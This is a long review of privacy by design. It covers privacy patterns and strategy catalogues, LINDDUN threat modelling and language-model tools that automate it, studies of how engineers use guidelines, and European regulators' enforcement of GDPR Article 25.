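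The ten schemes in Alkhariji, Rana and Perera's *Examining the Interplay Between Privacy by Design (PbD) Schemes and Privacy Patterns* (2020) have 94 elements in total, according to the paper's table, so the full set of comparisons involves nearly 7,000 judgements.

The researchers admit that many of their judgements are debatable. They decided that Location Granularity clearly follows the minimise strategy, because it reduces the quantity of data, and partly follows hide, because a neighbourhood is harder to link to a person than exact coordinates. The library files it under abstract. Each classification is reasonable and would help a developer understand what the pattern achieves, but none of them shows that a particular system needs it.

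The Cardiff team also tried the patterns on three example systems. They judged that 56 of the 74 applied to a system for monitoring diabetes treatment, 20 to one for evaluating performance in a leisure park, and 41 to CarFinder, a simple app that helps drivers find their parked cars. A GPS device in the car sends its location to a central server, and the driver's phone retrieves it.

Forty-one patterns seems like a lot for finding a parked car. At least five of them involve telling the driver about data collection, and a driver who received all those messages would probably stop reading them. Others call for layers of encryption and fake locations in the database. The list also includes "user data confinement", which here means storing the location on the driver's own device instead of in the cloud. A team that adopted it first could probably drop many of the other forty, including the fake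 locations, because there would be no central record of where people park.

The Cardiff team counted the patterns that *could* apply, and they acknowledge that this was subjective. To choose among them, a team would also need to know which ones make others unnecessary and which risks are serious enough to justify the work.

Others have tried to narrow the choice by describing the patterns better. *Land of the Lost* (Al-Momani, Wuyts and others, 2021) analysed the properties of 70 patterns so that developers could filter a collection quickly. It found that support for selection was limited because people did not understand those properties well enough. *Bridging the Gap Between GPDR and Software Development* (Saltarella, Desolda and colleagues, 2024) starts from the GDPR's requirements and from vulnerabilities in code. Better labels would shorten the search, but a team would still have to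 examine its own system to learn, for example, that a taxi company lets hotel staff follow its passengers.

### Starting from what could go wrong

That problem comes from the robotaxi study by Al-Momani and colleagues, who looked for threats before looking for patterns. They used LINDDUN, a method for building a privacy threat model. Such a model describes who or what could cause harm, how, and to which part of a system. Mina Deng, Kim Wuyts and colleagues introduced LINDDUN in 2011, and Wuyts wrote a doctoral thesis on it at KU Leuven in Belgium, *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (2015).

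The name is an acronym of its seven threat types. The definitions below follow *Bad Diagnosis* (2026), a study of mobile medical apps, and the examples show how each might arise in a driverless taxi service.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data to learn more about a person or group | The company infers a passenger's weekly routine from past rides |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | A home address reveals who took an "anonymous" ride |
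| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim or action to someone | A ride record stops a whistleblower from denying a meeting |
| Detecting | Learning by observation that someone is involved | A network operator notices that a phone is contacting the taxi service |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, using or sharing too much data | The car's manufacturer receives video from inside the car |
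| Unawareness and unintervenability | Failing to inform people or give them a say | Nobody tells the passenger who can follow the ride |
| Non-compliance | Departing from laws, standards or good practice | The company keeps ride records longer than the law allows |

Non-repudiation is a surprising item because banks usually want it, so that customers can't deny transfers they made. But a whistleblower or a voter may need to be able to deny what they did.

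An analyst checks a data flow diagram against these types. The diagram shows the people and organisations outside the system, the processes that handle data, the data stores, and the flows between them.

"Could someone link this data?" is a vague question, so LINDDUN includes threat trees that divide each threat type into narrower conditions. Linking, for example, divides into linking through an identifier, through combining data, and through inference. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) describes how these trees form a knowledge base together with concrete examples to help analysts with the more conceptual parts.

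The analyst then ranks the threats by likelihood and harm, and looks for a strategy to deal with each serious one. The early version of LINDDUN classified mitigation strategies and listed privacy-enhancing technologies to go with them. Even so, Al-Momani and colleagues think threat modelling methods in general offer limited guidance on mitigation.

In one taxi service, the person who books a ride can follow the car on a map and later see the route, the drop-off address and the fare. This seems harmless when people book for themselves, but a hotel receptionist who books a taxi for a guest can watch where the guest goes.

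The diagram shows the receptionist and the guest as separate people, with the guest's location flowing to the receptionist. This allows linking because it connects the guest with a destination that might reveal something sensitive. It also discloses too much, since the receptionist hardly needs the whole route. A team would probably rank this threat high if hotels and employers made many of the bookings. The team could reduce it by giving the person who books a less precise location. The researchers match the linking threat with this pattern, Location Granularity.

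### What the patterns could and couldn't fix

The full analysis covered 30 specific threats, all of which the taxi company could carry out. Existing patterns could mitigate 16 of them: all 12 linking and identifying threats and four of the five threats about awareness and control. They could mitigate none of the 13 data disclosure threats.

To fill the gaps, Al-Momani and colleagues suggest seven ideas for new patterns. Several sound basic: collect only the data the service requires, delete it once nobody needs it, limit third-party access, and let people correct or erase their data. Hoepman's list already has tactics for most of these. A team that picks the "destroy" tactic therefore knows in general what to do, but the library has no pattern showing how.

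The most surprising gap is the lack of a pattern for deletion. Most organisations that delete data face the same problems with backups, copies held by partners and records that tax law requires them to keep. Patterns should describe recurring problems like these, which have known trade-offs.

Even the figure of 16 is somewhat generous, because a pattern can help mitigate a threat without removing it, and the researchers worked on paper with a hypothetical service. They point out that a taxi can't pick someone up from an approximate location, so Location Granularity is more relevant to the company's later processing of the data. In an isolated area, even a vague location may reveal who ordered the car. Many threats also require several patterns at once, and the researchers found no guidance on how to combine them.

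### How good are the threat analyses?

A false alarm in a threat analysis wastes time, but somebody will usually notice it while looking for a solution. A missed threat is worse because the team won't look for a solution to it.

LINDDUN's developers tested it in three empirical studies that examined, among other things, how correct and complete its results were, how quickly people worked, and how easy it was to use. They found the studies encouraging overall, with some areas to improve. This is moderately good evidence that people can use the method, although outside evaluators would be more neutral.

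Some of the threats LINDDUN covers are also hard to measure. *Bad Diagnosis* used the framework to study medical apps, but found that not every category was relevant or measurable at scale, and concentrated on three threats. The threat trees can become outdated, as patterns can. LINDDUN's designers did not have generative AI in mind, and *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* argues that the method does not fully account for the risks these systems introduce.

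Since checking every element against every threat type is slow, researchers have tried giving the work to language models. *PILLAR* (2024) describes a tool with several ways of doing this. In the simplest, a language model reads a description of the system and suggests threats of each type. In another, several instances of the model, each told to act as a different kind of expert, debate whether a threat is present. In the most detailed, the model receives the threat trees and a description of one data flow, then looks for a threat at the flow's source, in the flow itself and at its destination. It also reports which branch of the tree the threat belongs to, which gives a human reviewer something specific to check.

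*PriMod4AI* (2026) compares PILLAR with a new tool, run on two different language models. One test system was a face authentication system with eight data flows. For each flow, the researchers recorded which LINDDUN types each tool identified and how many. The new tool often found a broad range of types for a single flow, but the researchers say the differences do not make one approach better than another.

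They are right to be cautious, because a tool that reported all seven types for every flow would get the highest possible count and be useless. Measuring missed threats and false alarms requires comparing the output with a list of threats that experts have agreed on. One of the two models tested, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. Current models are far more capable and may well be good at this work, but counting types isn't a way to find out.

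### Impact assessments and ISO 31700

Organisations often have to do a similar analysis by law. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any data processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, such as using health data on a large scale or systematically monitoring public places. A driverless taxi service that tracked and filmed its passengers would very probably need one.

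The assessment must contain at least four things:

1. a description of the planned processing and its purposes
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
4. the measures planned to address those risks

Where appropriate, the organisation should also ask the people affected, or their representatives, for their views. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the organisation has to consult the supervisory authority before starting.

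The description corresponds roughly to LINDDUN's diagram, the risks to its threats, and the measures to its mitigations. The fourth part, the question of necessity, is the main addition. Someone at the taxi company would have to explain why the car's manufacturer needs video from inside the car at all. Hoepman's strategies leave this question out, so a team that used only the catalogue could easily miss it.

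Article 35, however, gives no procedure for finding the risks. An organisation could fill the third part with general remarks about hackers and never notice the hotel receptionist. LINDDUN could supply the missing detail. Al-Momani and colleagues suggest that impact assessments could help in return, because teams need to agree on how serious each threat is before they can tell how much a pattern has improved things. *Privacy Impact Tree Analysis (PITA)* brings the two approaches closer together. An analyst using PITA first lists specific ways the system could contribute to privacy harms, including harms in how people are treated, and ranks them early to decide where to concentrate.

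Standards can make this work a routine part of product development. ISO 31700, published in 2023, sets high-level requirements for privacy by design in consumer goods and services. It covers the whole life of a product, including what happens to people's data when they stop using it. It doesn't specify which methods or technologies a company should use to design its privacy controls, so a company could follow the standard with LINDDUN, a pattern library or both. Regulators sometimes offer more direct help. *Guide to Privacy by Design*, from the Spanish supervisory authority AEPD, includes a section on catalogues of design patterns.

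### Threats first or good practices first?

Starting from threats is the better way to find problems peculiar to one system, such as those posed by the receptionist and the manufacturer, which a list of good practices does not contain. Al-Momani and colleagues were surprised at how many threats the manufacturer could carry out, given that it had no obvious need for personal data. A threat model also gives the team a reason to reject a pattern, which the Cardiff lists do not. If no serious threat calls for fake locations, the team can leave them out.

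The drawback is that analysts can only examine what is on their diagram, and they often have to narrow the analysis further. Al-Momani and colleagues left out detecting because they assumed that taking an occasional taxi reveals nothing sensitive. That is usually true, but a ride might be sensitive for someone who is supposed to be at home on sick leave. They also left out non-compliance because assessing it would have required a legal discussion. Both choices are sensible for a short study, but a company that made them and forgot about them would have a gap in its analysis.

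A list of good practices depends less on a team's imagination than a threat model does, and it takes less work to use. Almost every service should delete old data and have a plan for reporting breaches, and a team doesn't need a threat model to learn that. But a list reflects what people happened to write down. A team that worked through the main library would spend most of its time on notices and consent and hardly any on collecting less data.

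Neither the Cardiff team nor Al-Momani and colleagues compared designers given a threat model with designers given a list, so the case for either method rests mostly on argument. Still, the two methods seem to suit different stages. A threat analysis needs an existing design. Once someone has drawn CarFinder's data flows, the central server is already in the diagram, and the analyst will find threats to it and look for ways to reduce them. A designer who had gone through Hoepman's strategies first might have asked why the location should go to a server at all. It makes sense to use the strategies while the architecture is still undecided, then look for threats in the resulting design, and consult the pattern library only for the threats that remain.

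## What engineers do with strategies and patterns: surveys and experiments

Even a very good catalogue of privacy strategies changes nothing if the people who build systems never open it. Experiments on whether a catalogue helps engineers who are given one have had fairly good results, but surveys and interviews about whether engineers use one unprompted are discouraging.

### Ten engineers and three rounds of design

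Perera, Barhamgi and colleagues (2017), in *Designing Privacy-aware Internet of Things Applications*, tested a list of guidelines that they had derived from Hoepman's eight strategies and that an engineer could follow more directly than the strategies themselves. One guideline under "minimise" is to take in as little raw data as possible. For example, an app that needs to know whether someone is walking or sitting can work that out from the motion sensor and then delete the readings.

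They recruited ten software engineers from the staff and students of two British universities. Five were novices with up to three years' experience, and five were "experts" with between four and ten. Each engineer sat down with a researcher and designed three applications:

- a system that uses wearable sensors to follow patients recovering from physical disabilities
- a system that tracks volunteers in a city's parks, so that an official can plan better paths and exercise areas
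- a system that measures how long visitors queue for rides at a chain of amusement parks

The researcher played the client and kept the descriptions vague so the engineers would have to ask questions. In the first round, the engineers had about 50 minutes, and the researcher said nothing about privacy. The researcher then showed them two short videos by the campaign group Privacy International and gave them 20 minutes to improve the privacy of their designs. In the last round, they received the guidelines and had another 20 minutes.

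Perera and colleagues had worked out in advance which of 15 guidelines applied to each application. This gave 41 possible measures across the three designs. The engineers identified the following numbers on average:

| Round | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Told to consider privacy | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Given the guidelines | 32.6 | 30.4 |

These differences are large, and the first row still overstates how much the engineers considered privacy, because they included the most common measures in that round for other reasons. An engineer might average the readings over a few minutes because the client only wanted averages. Only one of the ten explicitly discussed privacy in the first round. That engineer suggested that the park system could count mobile phones to learn how many people were there without identifying them.

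Software experience made little difference once the researcher had brought up privacy. The experts had built more systems but had apparently not learned much about privacy from them.

The paper's total doesn't quite match its averages. Five novices averaging 32.6 measures and five experts averaging 30.4 would total 315, but Perera and colleagues report 308, which is 75% of the possible 410. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

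### Why the improvement is smaller than it looks

The experiment had no control group, and everyone did the rounds in the same order. The engineers had already spent more than an hour thinking about the same three designs when they saw the guidelines, and they then had another 20 minutes to work on the designs. They would probably have thought of a few more measures in that time without the guidelines. It is hard to believe that they would have gone from 7 to 31, but the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the guidelines.

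The researcher also helped. One engineer had designed the amusement park system to send a full video feed to a remote server, and didn't think the guideline about raw data applied. When the researcher asked whether it was necessary to send the entire video, the engineer realised that the camera could extract number plates and send only those. The guideline improved the design, but only with help from someone who understood it.

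A more serious problem is that the score counts items on the list the engineers had just received, and people who have seen the answers will give more of them. Good ideas that weren't among the 15 guidelines earned nothing. Three participants suggested authentication, which Perera and colleagues classed as security. Three suggested getting people's consent, which was in the full set of guidelines but not in the part used for the experiment. The second-round scores therefore probably understate what the engineers could do on their own.

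A design with more privacy measures isn't always better. For the park system, one expert proposed sensors in the ground and motion detectors in place of volunteers with wearable devices. This would avoid collecting any personal data and make several of the guidelines irrelevant. Another participant took the guideline on distributed processing to mean sending the data to several cloud servers. Perera and colleagues thought this would add cost and complexity to the park system and do little for privacy, yet a count of measures could easily favour it over the design that collects no personal data.

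The experiment does support the more modest claim that a list reminds people of things they already half know. One expert said she knew from her own studies that she should limit how long she kept data, but hadn't thought about it while designing. A checklist helps prevent this kind of lapse. Perera and colleagues compare their guidelines to the checklists that surgeons and pilots use, and the comparison seems fair.

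### Using a list alone, and using one inside a tool

Most engineers won't have a researcher next to them, so Perera and colleagues ran a second study online, with 16 master's students at a French university. The students had three days. They first suggested their own privacy measures for the same applications, mostly authentication and encryption. They then saw the guidelines one at a time and had to say how they would apply each one or why they couldn't.

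The students refused guidelines more often than the engineers had. Some refusals were mistakes, such as one student's view that data didn't need to be distributed if all of it was strongly encrypted, when whoever holds the key could still combine it. Others are harder to judge. A student rejected grouping patients' data into categories because it "lacks precision in a medical context", which might be true for some treatments and false for others. Perera and colleagues suggest that the students felt less pressure to agree, and that they may also have concentrated less without supervision. They considered this study much closer to real working conditions, so the figure of about 77% for measures the engineers identified under supervision is probably optimistic.

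If engineers misunderstand a printed list, presenting it better might help. PARROT is a design tool, developed partly at Cardiff University, in which an engineer draws a system of connected devices. The software asks privacy questions about each part and flags problems with colours. Alhirabi, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Patterns for IoT Application Developers*, tested it with 12 computer science students who worked in pairs on a smart home. Three pairs used PARROT and three used Mural, an ordinary online whiteboard. All of them had a 20-minute introduction to privacy and the same list of 20 privacy patterns, so the study tested the tool rather than the patterns.

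The PARROT pairs did better, both on privacy principles and on putting patterns in reasonable places. Alhirabi and colleagues report p-values of 0.046 and 0.0495, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Their test gives these values when all three pairs in one group score higher than all three in the other. But there are only 20 ways to divide six pairs into two groups of three, and in two of them one group has the three highest scores. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this clear one time in ten. A privacy lawyer also helped design PARROT and a lawyer scored the principles, so a more independent judge would have been preferable.

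One pair of students said they struggled with privacy patterns because there were so many documents, laws and devices to consider, whereas PARROT showed them what each part of the system needed. So the tool seems to have helped them choose. A larger paper in the same line of work, *Designing Privacy-Aware IoT Applications for Unregulated Domains* (2024), reports two controlled laboratory studies with 42 developers. It concludes that such tools can make novice developers more aware of privacy requirements while they design. That awareness is useful, but it does not ensure that the resulting systems protect people.

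### What developers do when nobody hands them a list

Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams*, surveyed 362 people in 23 countries between February and April 2023. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The group included managers, testers and security specialists, but the questions about privacy by design went only to the 198 software designers and developers.

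Of these, 91 (about 46%) said they were aware of privacy by design, 54 said they were not, 49 weren't sure, and four preferred not to say. Among the 91 who knew it, 52 (57.1%) said they had used its strategies, or roughly a quarter of all the developers in the survey.

Prybylo and colleagues also asked developers to list any strategies they knew or had used, and sorted the answers under Hoepman's eight headings. The table shows the results beside the number of patterns that Al-Momani and colleagues counted in the main public library in 2024.

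| Strategy | Mentions by developers | Patterns in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 22 | 11 |
| Minimise | 21 | 4 |
| Inform | 17 | 33 |
| Control | 12 | 22 |
| Separate | 7 | 3 |
| Demonstrate | 4 | 0 |
| Abstract | 2 | 1 |
| Enforce | 1 | 4 |

Four strategies account for 72 of the 86 mentions. The library doesn't seem to explain this, since "Minimise" came second with only four patterns in it. One developer explained that "Minimise" was the most straightforward strategy. People can grasp the idea of collecting less data without reading a pattern. "Separate" is less obvious, and only seven people mentioned it.

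"Enforce" came last with a single mention, even though Hoepman relied on it for much of what the law requires. The low count may be because only developers were asked this question, and writing a privacy policy and making staff follow it is often a manager's job.

These numbers probably overstate how well developers know and use the strategies. The question covered strategies they merely knew as well as ones they had used, and somebody who wrote "encryption" could count under "hide" without having heard of Hoepman. The participants also knew beforehand that the survey was about privacy, so it may have attracted people who care about it. And people tend to remember themselves as more careful than they were. In the experiment by Perera and colleagues, most of the engineers claimed after seeing the guidelines that they had already thought of some of them, but their drawings showed no sign of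 it. If engineers misremember what they did an hour ago, they are unlikely to be more accurate in a survey about their careers.

Other answers in the survey also suggest that methodical privacy work is rare. Only 43 of 311 people said their team had ever produced a privacy impact assessment, and about a quarter didn't know. Among developers who named the privacy-enhancing technologies they used, around 70% mentioned encryption, but fewer than one in ten mentioned removing or replacing people's identities. Familiarity with privacy by design was about the same in Europe as in North America, even though Article 25 had been in force for almost five years. Still, three quarters of the developers were confident in their company's privacy and security measures.

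### Why so few engineers use the strategies

Interviews suggest that engineers' unfamiliarity with strategies and patterns is only part of the problem. *Privacy by designers* (Hadar, Hasson and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 27 developers who designed software in fields such as telecommunications, business systems and healthcare, and who had 12 years' experience on average. The interviews took place in 2013 and early 2014, before the GDPR.

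When Hadar and colleagues asked the 27 developers what privacy meant, most talked about security, such as hackers, passwords and leaks. Only one mentioned collecting less data. A developer who thinks of privacy as keeping intruders out will encrypt the database and consider the job done, since on this view the company that owns the database is not a threat. All 27 had used encryption, but when asked for an example of a privacy solution they had implemented, 11 had none and couldn't recall any strategy. The other 16 gave one example each. Six of these were security measures, seven relied on policies, and only three built privacy into the system's architecture.

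A catalogue could help with this, since it would at least show such developers that "hide" is one strategy among eight. It would do less about Hadar and colleagues' other finding, which concerns what they call organisational climate, employees' shared sense of what their employer expects and rewards. This may differ a lot from the official policy. Ten of the 27 described a climate that supported privacy, with clear rules or training, and the other 17 described one that worked against it. One of the 17 said that the company ought to delete business data after four or five years, when it became obsolete, but added, "We do not delete [data]. Ever." Another sometimes wondered whether collecting certain information was legal, but said that "once I'm told to leave it, I go along with the organization".

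The first of these developers had thought of deleting old data without the help of a catalogue, but the employer wanted to keep it. Several others assumed that the business came first. One preferred to collect data by default because "we make a living by it".

Seventeen of the developers said clearly that privacy was not their responsibility, six said that it was, and four were undecided. These 17 were not necessarily the same people as the 17 who described a bad climate. Privacy by design assumes that designers will take responsibility for privacy. If most designers expect the legal or security department to handle it, few will read a catalogue written for them.

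Some companies change only after something goes wrong. One interviewee worked for a company that had given a customer's call records to his wife, who learned from them that he was having an affair. After it was sued, the company wrote a procedure for checking who was asking for records. Many privacy procedures probably come about this way, although Cavoukian's first principle calls for the opposite.

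Interviews like these can mislead, because people's memories are unreliable and 27 developers can't represent a profession. Hadar and colleagues expected developers' real behaviour to be worse than the interviews suggested, since the interviewees were thinking about privacy and had no deadline when they answered.

Developers also learn from each other, but they learn only part of the catalogue this way. Mohammad Tahaei, Tianshi Li and Kami Vaniea studied 119 answers to privacy questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Theophilou and Kapitsaki (2026) report in *Examining Software Developers' Needs for Privacy Enforcing Techniques* that the advice concentrated on complying with regulations and keeping data confidential. Prybylo and colleagues note that the common strategies in the advice were the same four that topped their own survey. We would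 expect this if programmers mainly pass on what they already know. Someone who asks how to get an app through a legal review will learn how to write a consent screen, but probably won't hear that the app could do without the data.

The GDPR seems to have made practitioners care more about privacy, without yet giving them a habit of going through the design options. Iwaya, Babar and Rashid (2022), in *Privacy Engineering in the Wild*, interviewed 30 practitioners from nine countries, many of them outside Europe and North America. They found more awareness of privacy than earlier interviewers had, and thought that privacy laws had influenced both individuals and companies for the better. But encryption was still much more common than other strategies, most practitioners didn't know the relevant standards, and companies dealt with privacy project by project, without much of a system. The interviews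 also confirmed that the organisation's climate had a powerful effect.

### From a diagram to working code

Implementing a requirement such as "delete after thirty days" in software is harder than writing it on a diagram, and recent evidence on how well developers do it is worrying. Horstmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for Bugging You So Much*, gave 30 professional developers five hours to complete three programming tasks that involved personal data. One group of ten received no special instructions, a second was prompted to consider privacy, and a third could also consult a privacy expert. The table shows how many of the solutions fully complied with the GDPR.

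| Group | Fully compliant solutions |
|---|---|
| No instructions about privacy | 1 of 30 |
| Told to consider privacy | 3 of 29 |
| Able to consult an expert | 7 of 30 |

Counting partly compliant solutions raises the totals only to 3, 6 and 8, so about three quarters of the solutions fell short even when an expert was available. One reason is that developers seldom used the expert's help. They mostly had little confidence in their solutions, but only four of the ten with access to the expert asked whether their solutions were compliant.

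In the design experiment, when Perera and colleagues told engineers to consider privacy, the average number of measures in their designs rose from about one to almost seven. A similar prompt did very little to improve working code. The two studies differ in many ways, including their standards. A design earned credit for each measure, whereas a program had to satisfy the law. Still, the comparison suggests that remembering a measure is easier than implementing it.

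None of these developers had a catalogue, so the result is not evidence that catalogues fail. A pattern with tested code might have helped them a lot, but few patterns have any. Prybylo and colleagues point out that privacy patterns describe solutions at a high level and still lack implementations, and they suggest that researchers try to generate code from them.

None of these studies measured whether a system built with a catalogue harmed fewer people once it was in use. The researchers counted measures in drawings, scored designs, checked programs against the law, or asked people what they did. The closest evidence comes from a question about privacy breaches in the 2023 survey. Prybylo and colleagues found no significant link between the number of breaches and whether the company had a privacy officer, but they didn't compare companies that used the strategies with companies that didn't.

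Research on the surgical checklist shows what better evidence would look like, because it measured results for patients. Perera and colleagues cite reductions of 23% in deaths and 40% in complications. A study that only counted how many checklist items surgeons could name while holding the list would have persuaded few hospitals.

Such a study would be difficult to run for privacy. People often never learn that someone has misused their data, and a company with good logs may report more breaches than one that doesn't monitor for them. Still, researchers could follow matched teams for a year or two, count complaints and breaches, and measure how much unnecessary data the finished systems contain. Until somebody does this, the claim that privacy catalogues protect people depends on the reasonable but untested assumption that better designs lead to less harm.

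### Asking a website or an AI assistant

Developers also have quicker sources of advice than catalogues. In the 2023 survey, about 70% of the developers used Stack Overflow for privacy questions at least once a month, and more than half found such forums very or extremely useful. When the forums didn't help, developers asked colleagues or privacy experts, or used AI tools.

There isn't much evidence on how good the AI advice is. Prybylo and colleagues cite a comparison of ChatGPT with Stack Overflow in which Stack Overflow's answers were more accurate in about 30% of cases. That comparison is more than two years old and today's models are far more capable, so it is weak evidence of what a developer would get now.

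Developers do seem to want this kind of help. Theophilou and Kapitsaki surveyed 68 developers about what they needed to comply with privacy law, and most wanted more automated tools. The survey asked how far they agreed with statements, for example that automatic detection of privacy risks in code would significantly help their work. Such statements are easy to agree with, and people who say they want a tool don't always use it. Developers with more privacy experience also had more concerns about privacy tools.

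An AI assistant that knew every pattern could find the right one for a developer, but only if the developer asked. In the first round of the experiment by Perera and colleagues, the engineers could ask the client anything they liked. They asked about sensors, data rates and what the client meant by "movements of people", but hardly ever about privacy. An assistant that only answers questions would have helped them no more than a catalogue they never opened. One that interrupted to ask why the system needed names might do better, since PARROT's questions led some of the students to think about things they had missed.

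## How regulators have judged privacy by design

Design catalogues are optional for engineers, but Article 25 of the GDPR has been binding on their employers since May 2018. Supervisory authorities, the public bodies that enforce data protection law, can fine organisations that break it. Their decisions are a large public record of outsiders judging whether a system protects privacy well enough.

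### What Article 25 requires

The duty under Article 25 falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. According to the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (2021), which brings the national authorities together, it binds every controller, however small or simple the processing. It does not bind processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, or software makers, which the GDPR only encourages to design for data protection. This leaves an awkward gap, because the engineers who make the main design choices often work for a supplier without the duty, and the customer who has it may be unable to change the product.

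Authorities have held organisations responsible for what their suppliers do. *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (Michelakaki and Barros Vale, 2023), a review of 92 cases for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, describes how Belgium's finance ministry required people to create a Microsoft account to read tax documents online. The ministry argued that Microsoft had made the login compulsory on its own initiative. The Belgian authority answered that the ministry had chosen Microsoft's service and so remained responsible for data protection by design. In Poland, intruders copied the data of more than 120,000 customers of the energy company Fortum after a contractor failed to secure a new database. The Polish authority found that Fortum had violated Article 25 by failing to supervise the contractor's work.

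The duty begins when a controller decides how to process the data and lasts until the processing ends. After the Finnish publisher Otavamedia changed its email provider, for seven months messages from people asking about their data did not reach customer service. A simple test after the switch would have revealed the fault. The Finnish authority fined the company 85,000 euros.

Controllers must adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put data protection principles into effect and protect people's rights. The GDPR does not define a measure. Article 25 gives a single example, pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. The Board's guidelines add others, from advanced technology to basic staff training. In choosing measures, a controller has to weigh four factors:

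- the state of the art, meaning what current technology and good practice make possible
- the cost of implementation
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing
- the likelihood and severity of the risks to people's rights and freedoms

Regulators rarely accept cost as an excuse. Bologna's airport ran an application for whistleblowers that stored their data without encryption, and argued that encryption would be too expensive. The Italian data protection authority rejected the argument and fined the airport 40,000 euros.

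Article 25 also covers default settings. Unless the user chooses otherwise, a system should process only the data necessary for each purpose, and should not show it to an unlimited number of people. Instagram broke this rule with its business accounts, which were open to children. Until 2019, a child who switched to one had to display contact details on their profile, and new business accounts were public unless the user changed the setting. Instagram had restricted direct messages to minors, but the Irish authority considered that such measures dealt with problems after they arose instead of preventing them.

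In a 2023 case about unauthorised access to data held by Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice of the EU held that such access does not by itself prove that the controller's measures were inappropriate, and that the controller must have a chance to show otherwise. Some scholars had thought a leak did prove measures inadequate under Article 25, because that article requires them to be effective. The case concerned Articles 24 and 32, but the court's reasoning seems to fit Article 25 equally well. An organisation that can explain why it chose its measures is therefore in a much better position than one that can't, even if both suffer the same attack.

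### Too vague, or usefully flexible?

Many legal scholars are annoyed that Article 25 of the GDPR doesn't list approved measures. Ari Waldman argued in 2020 that its wording is so vague that it is meaningless, and that the article repeats other parts of the GDPR and has "no identity of its own". Lee Bygrave complained in 2017 that the language makes it harder for lawmakers and the people who build information systems to communicate. He also predicted that authorities would find it hard to impose stiff penalties for breaking such a general rule.

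Dewitte (2024), in *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments*, calls Article 25's vagueness "a feature rather than a bug". He argues that a law naming specific techniques would date quickly and let companies ignore any risk its drafters hadn't thought of. He also argues that Article 25 goes beyond other rules by adding a duty to fit the protection to the risk and a duty to start early.

Dewitte cites a case against Proximus, a Belgian telecommunications company, to show how broad wording can extend a legal duty. Article 19 of the GDPR required Proximus to pass on a person's erasure request to anyone it had sent the data to. The Court of Justice used the general wording of two other articles to extend this duty to the telephone operator that had supplied the data, which could otherwise have supplied it again. The case illustrates the point well, although neither of those two articles was Article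 25.

Bygrave's prediction about penalties has proved wrong. By the end of 2023, 167 of the 2,173 entries in a public database of GDPR enforcement relied on Article 25(1), and some of the largest fines ever issued involved it. Michelakaki and Barros Vale conclude from the cases they studied that the provision is not too vague to enforce.

But Bygrave's complaint about the people who build systems still holds, because a regulator's ability to fine a company afterwards doesn't make the rule easier to build from. Dewitte accepts that flexibility makes the rule less certain at the start, but he thinks the authorities and their guidance will gradually supply what the text leaves out. Whether they have done so depends partly on design catalogues.

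### Regulators' own catalogues

Some authorities adopted the catalogues in their guidance. Spain's AEPD published a guide in October 2019 that covers design strategies, design patterns and privacy-enhancing technologies. The French authority has a catalogue of controls to accompany impact assessments, a guide for software developers and a website of design examples. Norway's guidance sets out measures for each stage of software development and includes a checklist for the design stage. The European Data Protection Board lists "key elements" of a good design for each data protection principle, though these are neither complete nor binding.

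AEPD has also written enthusiastically about homomorphic encryption, especially for sensitive data. The technique lets a cloud company compute on data without being able to read it. AEPD thinks zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact such as their age without revealing more, could help with age checks, but warns that people might still be profiled or identified through their devices. This is close to what a good pattern gives an engineer, since it covers the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

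In its guidelines, the Board does not specify which engineering methods or privacy-enhancing technologies would satisfy the law, and it warns that the technologies may not be enough on their own. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, once had an online repository of these technologies, and Dewitte questions the decision to abandon it.

Authorities seem to have made much less use of catalogues when judging a design. The conclusions of the two large reviews mention no case of an authority grading a system against Hoepman's strategies or a pattern library. Some authorities do use published security guidance. When outsiders got into the customer database of a Polish online retailer that relied on passwords alone, the Polish authority cited ENISA's advice in recommending a second login step. Irish investigators expected Facebook to have considered guidance from ENISA and American and international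 standards bodies, but were open to other approaches if the company could explain its reasons.

A privacy catalogue could also help to show what the state of the art is, since the Board accepts that recognised frameworks and standards can do this. A company that skipped a well-known and inexpensive measure would then have to explain why. The catalogue would need to be current and widely respected, which the main public library of patterns is not.

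### What 177 decisions penalised

Dewitte reviewed 177 decisions from 26 authorities in 24 countries, up to the end of 2023. He reads Article 25 together with Article 24, which requires controllers to ensure compliance and be able to demonstrate it, so some of the decisions rest on Article 24 instead. Most of the measures that authorities found missing fall into a few groups, the largest of which is missing or weak risk assessment.

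| What was missing | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A Polish waste company guarded against theft, but not against authorised staff leaking a printed list of quarantined households |
| Documentation | The Irish Credit Bureau kept no record of changes to its code and the tests that should have preceded them |
| Internal policies | A Hungarian employer had no rules on archiving former employees' email, and kept private messages |
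| Access control | An Italian health authority gave all its staff the same access to patients' data |
| Encryption | A Belgian laboratory let doctors fetch patients' test results through an unencrypted website |
| Testing | Fortum's contractor did not test the new database's security functions during development |
| Training | A Croatian school lost a diploma while moving premises, and the authority called for continuous staff education |

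Few of these failings needed advanced technology to fix, and some were old problems. St Olavs Hospital in Norway did not log activity on certain files, so it couldn't check whether staff had opened them. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights had condemned much the same weakness at a Finnish hospital.

Most of the missing measures fall under Hoepman's strategies "enforce", "demonstrate" and "hide". Engineers know "hide" well but rarely mention the other two, and the main pattern library contains little on either, although authorities often find fault in these areas. They most often find fault with risk assessment, which isn't one of the eight strategies, so a team would need a method such as LINDDUN for it.

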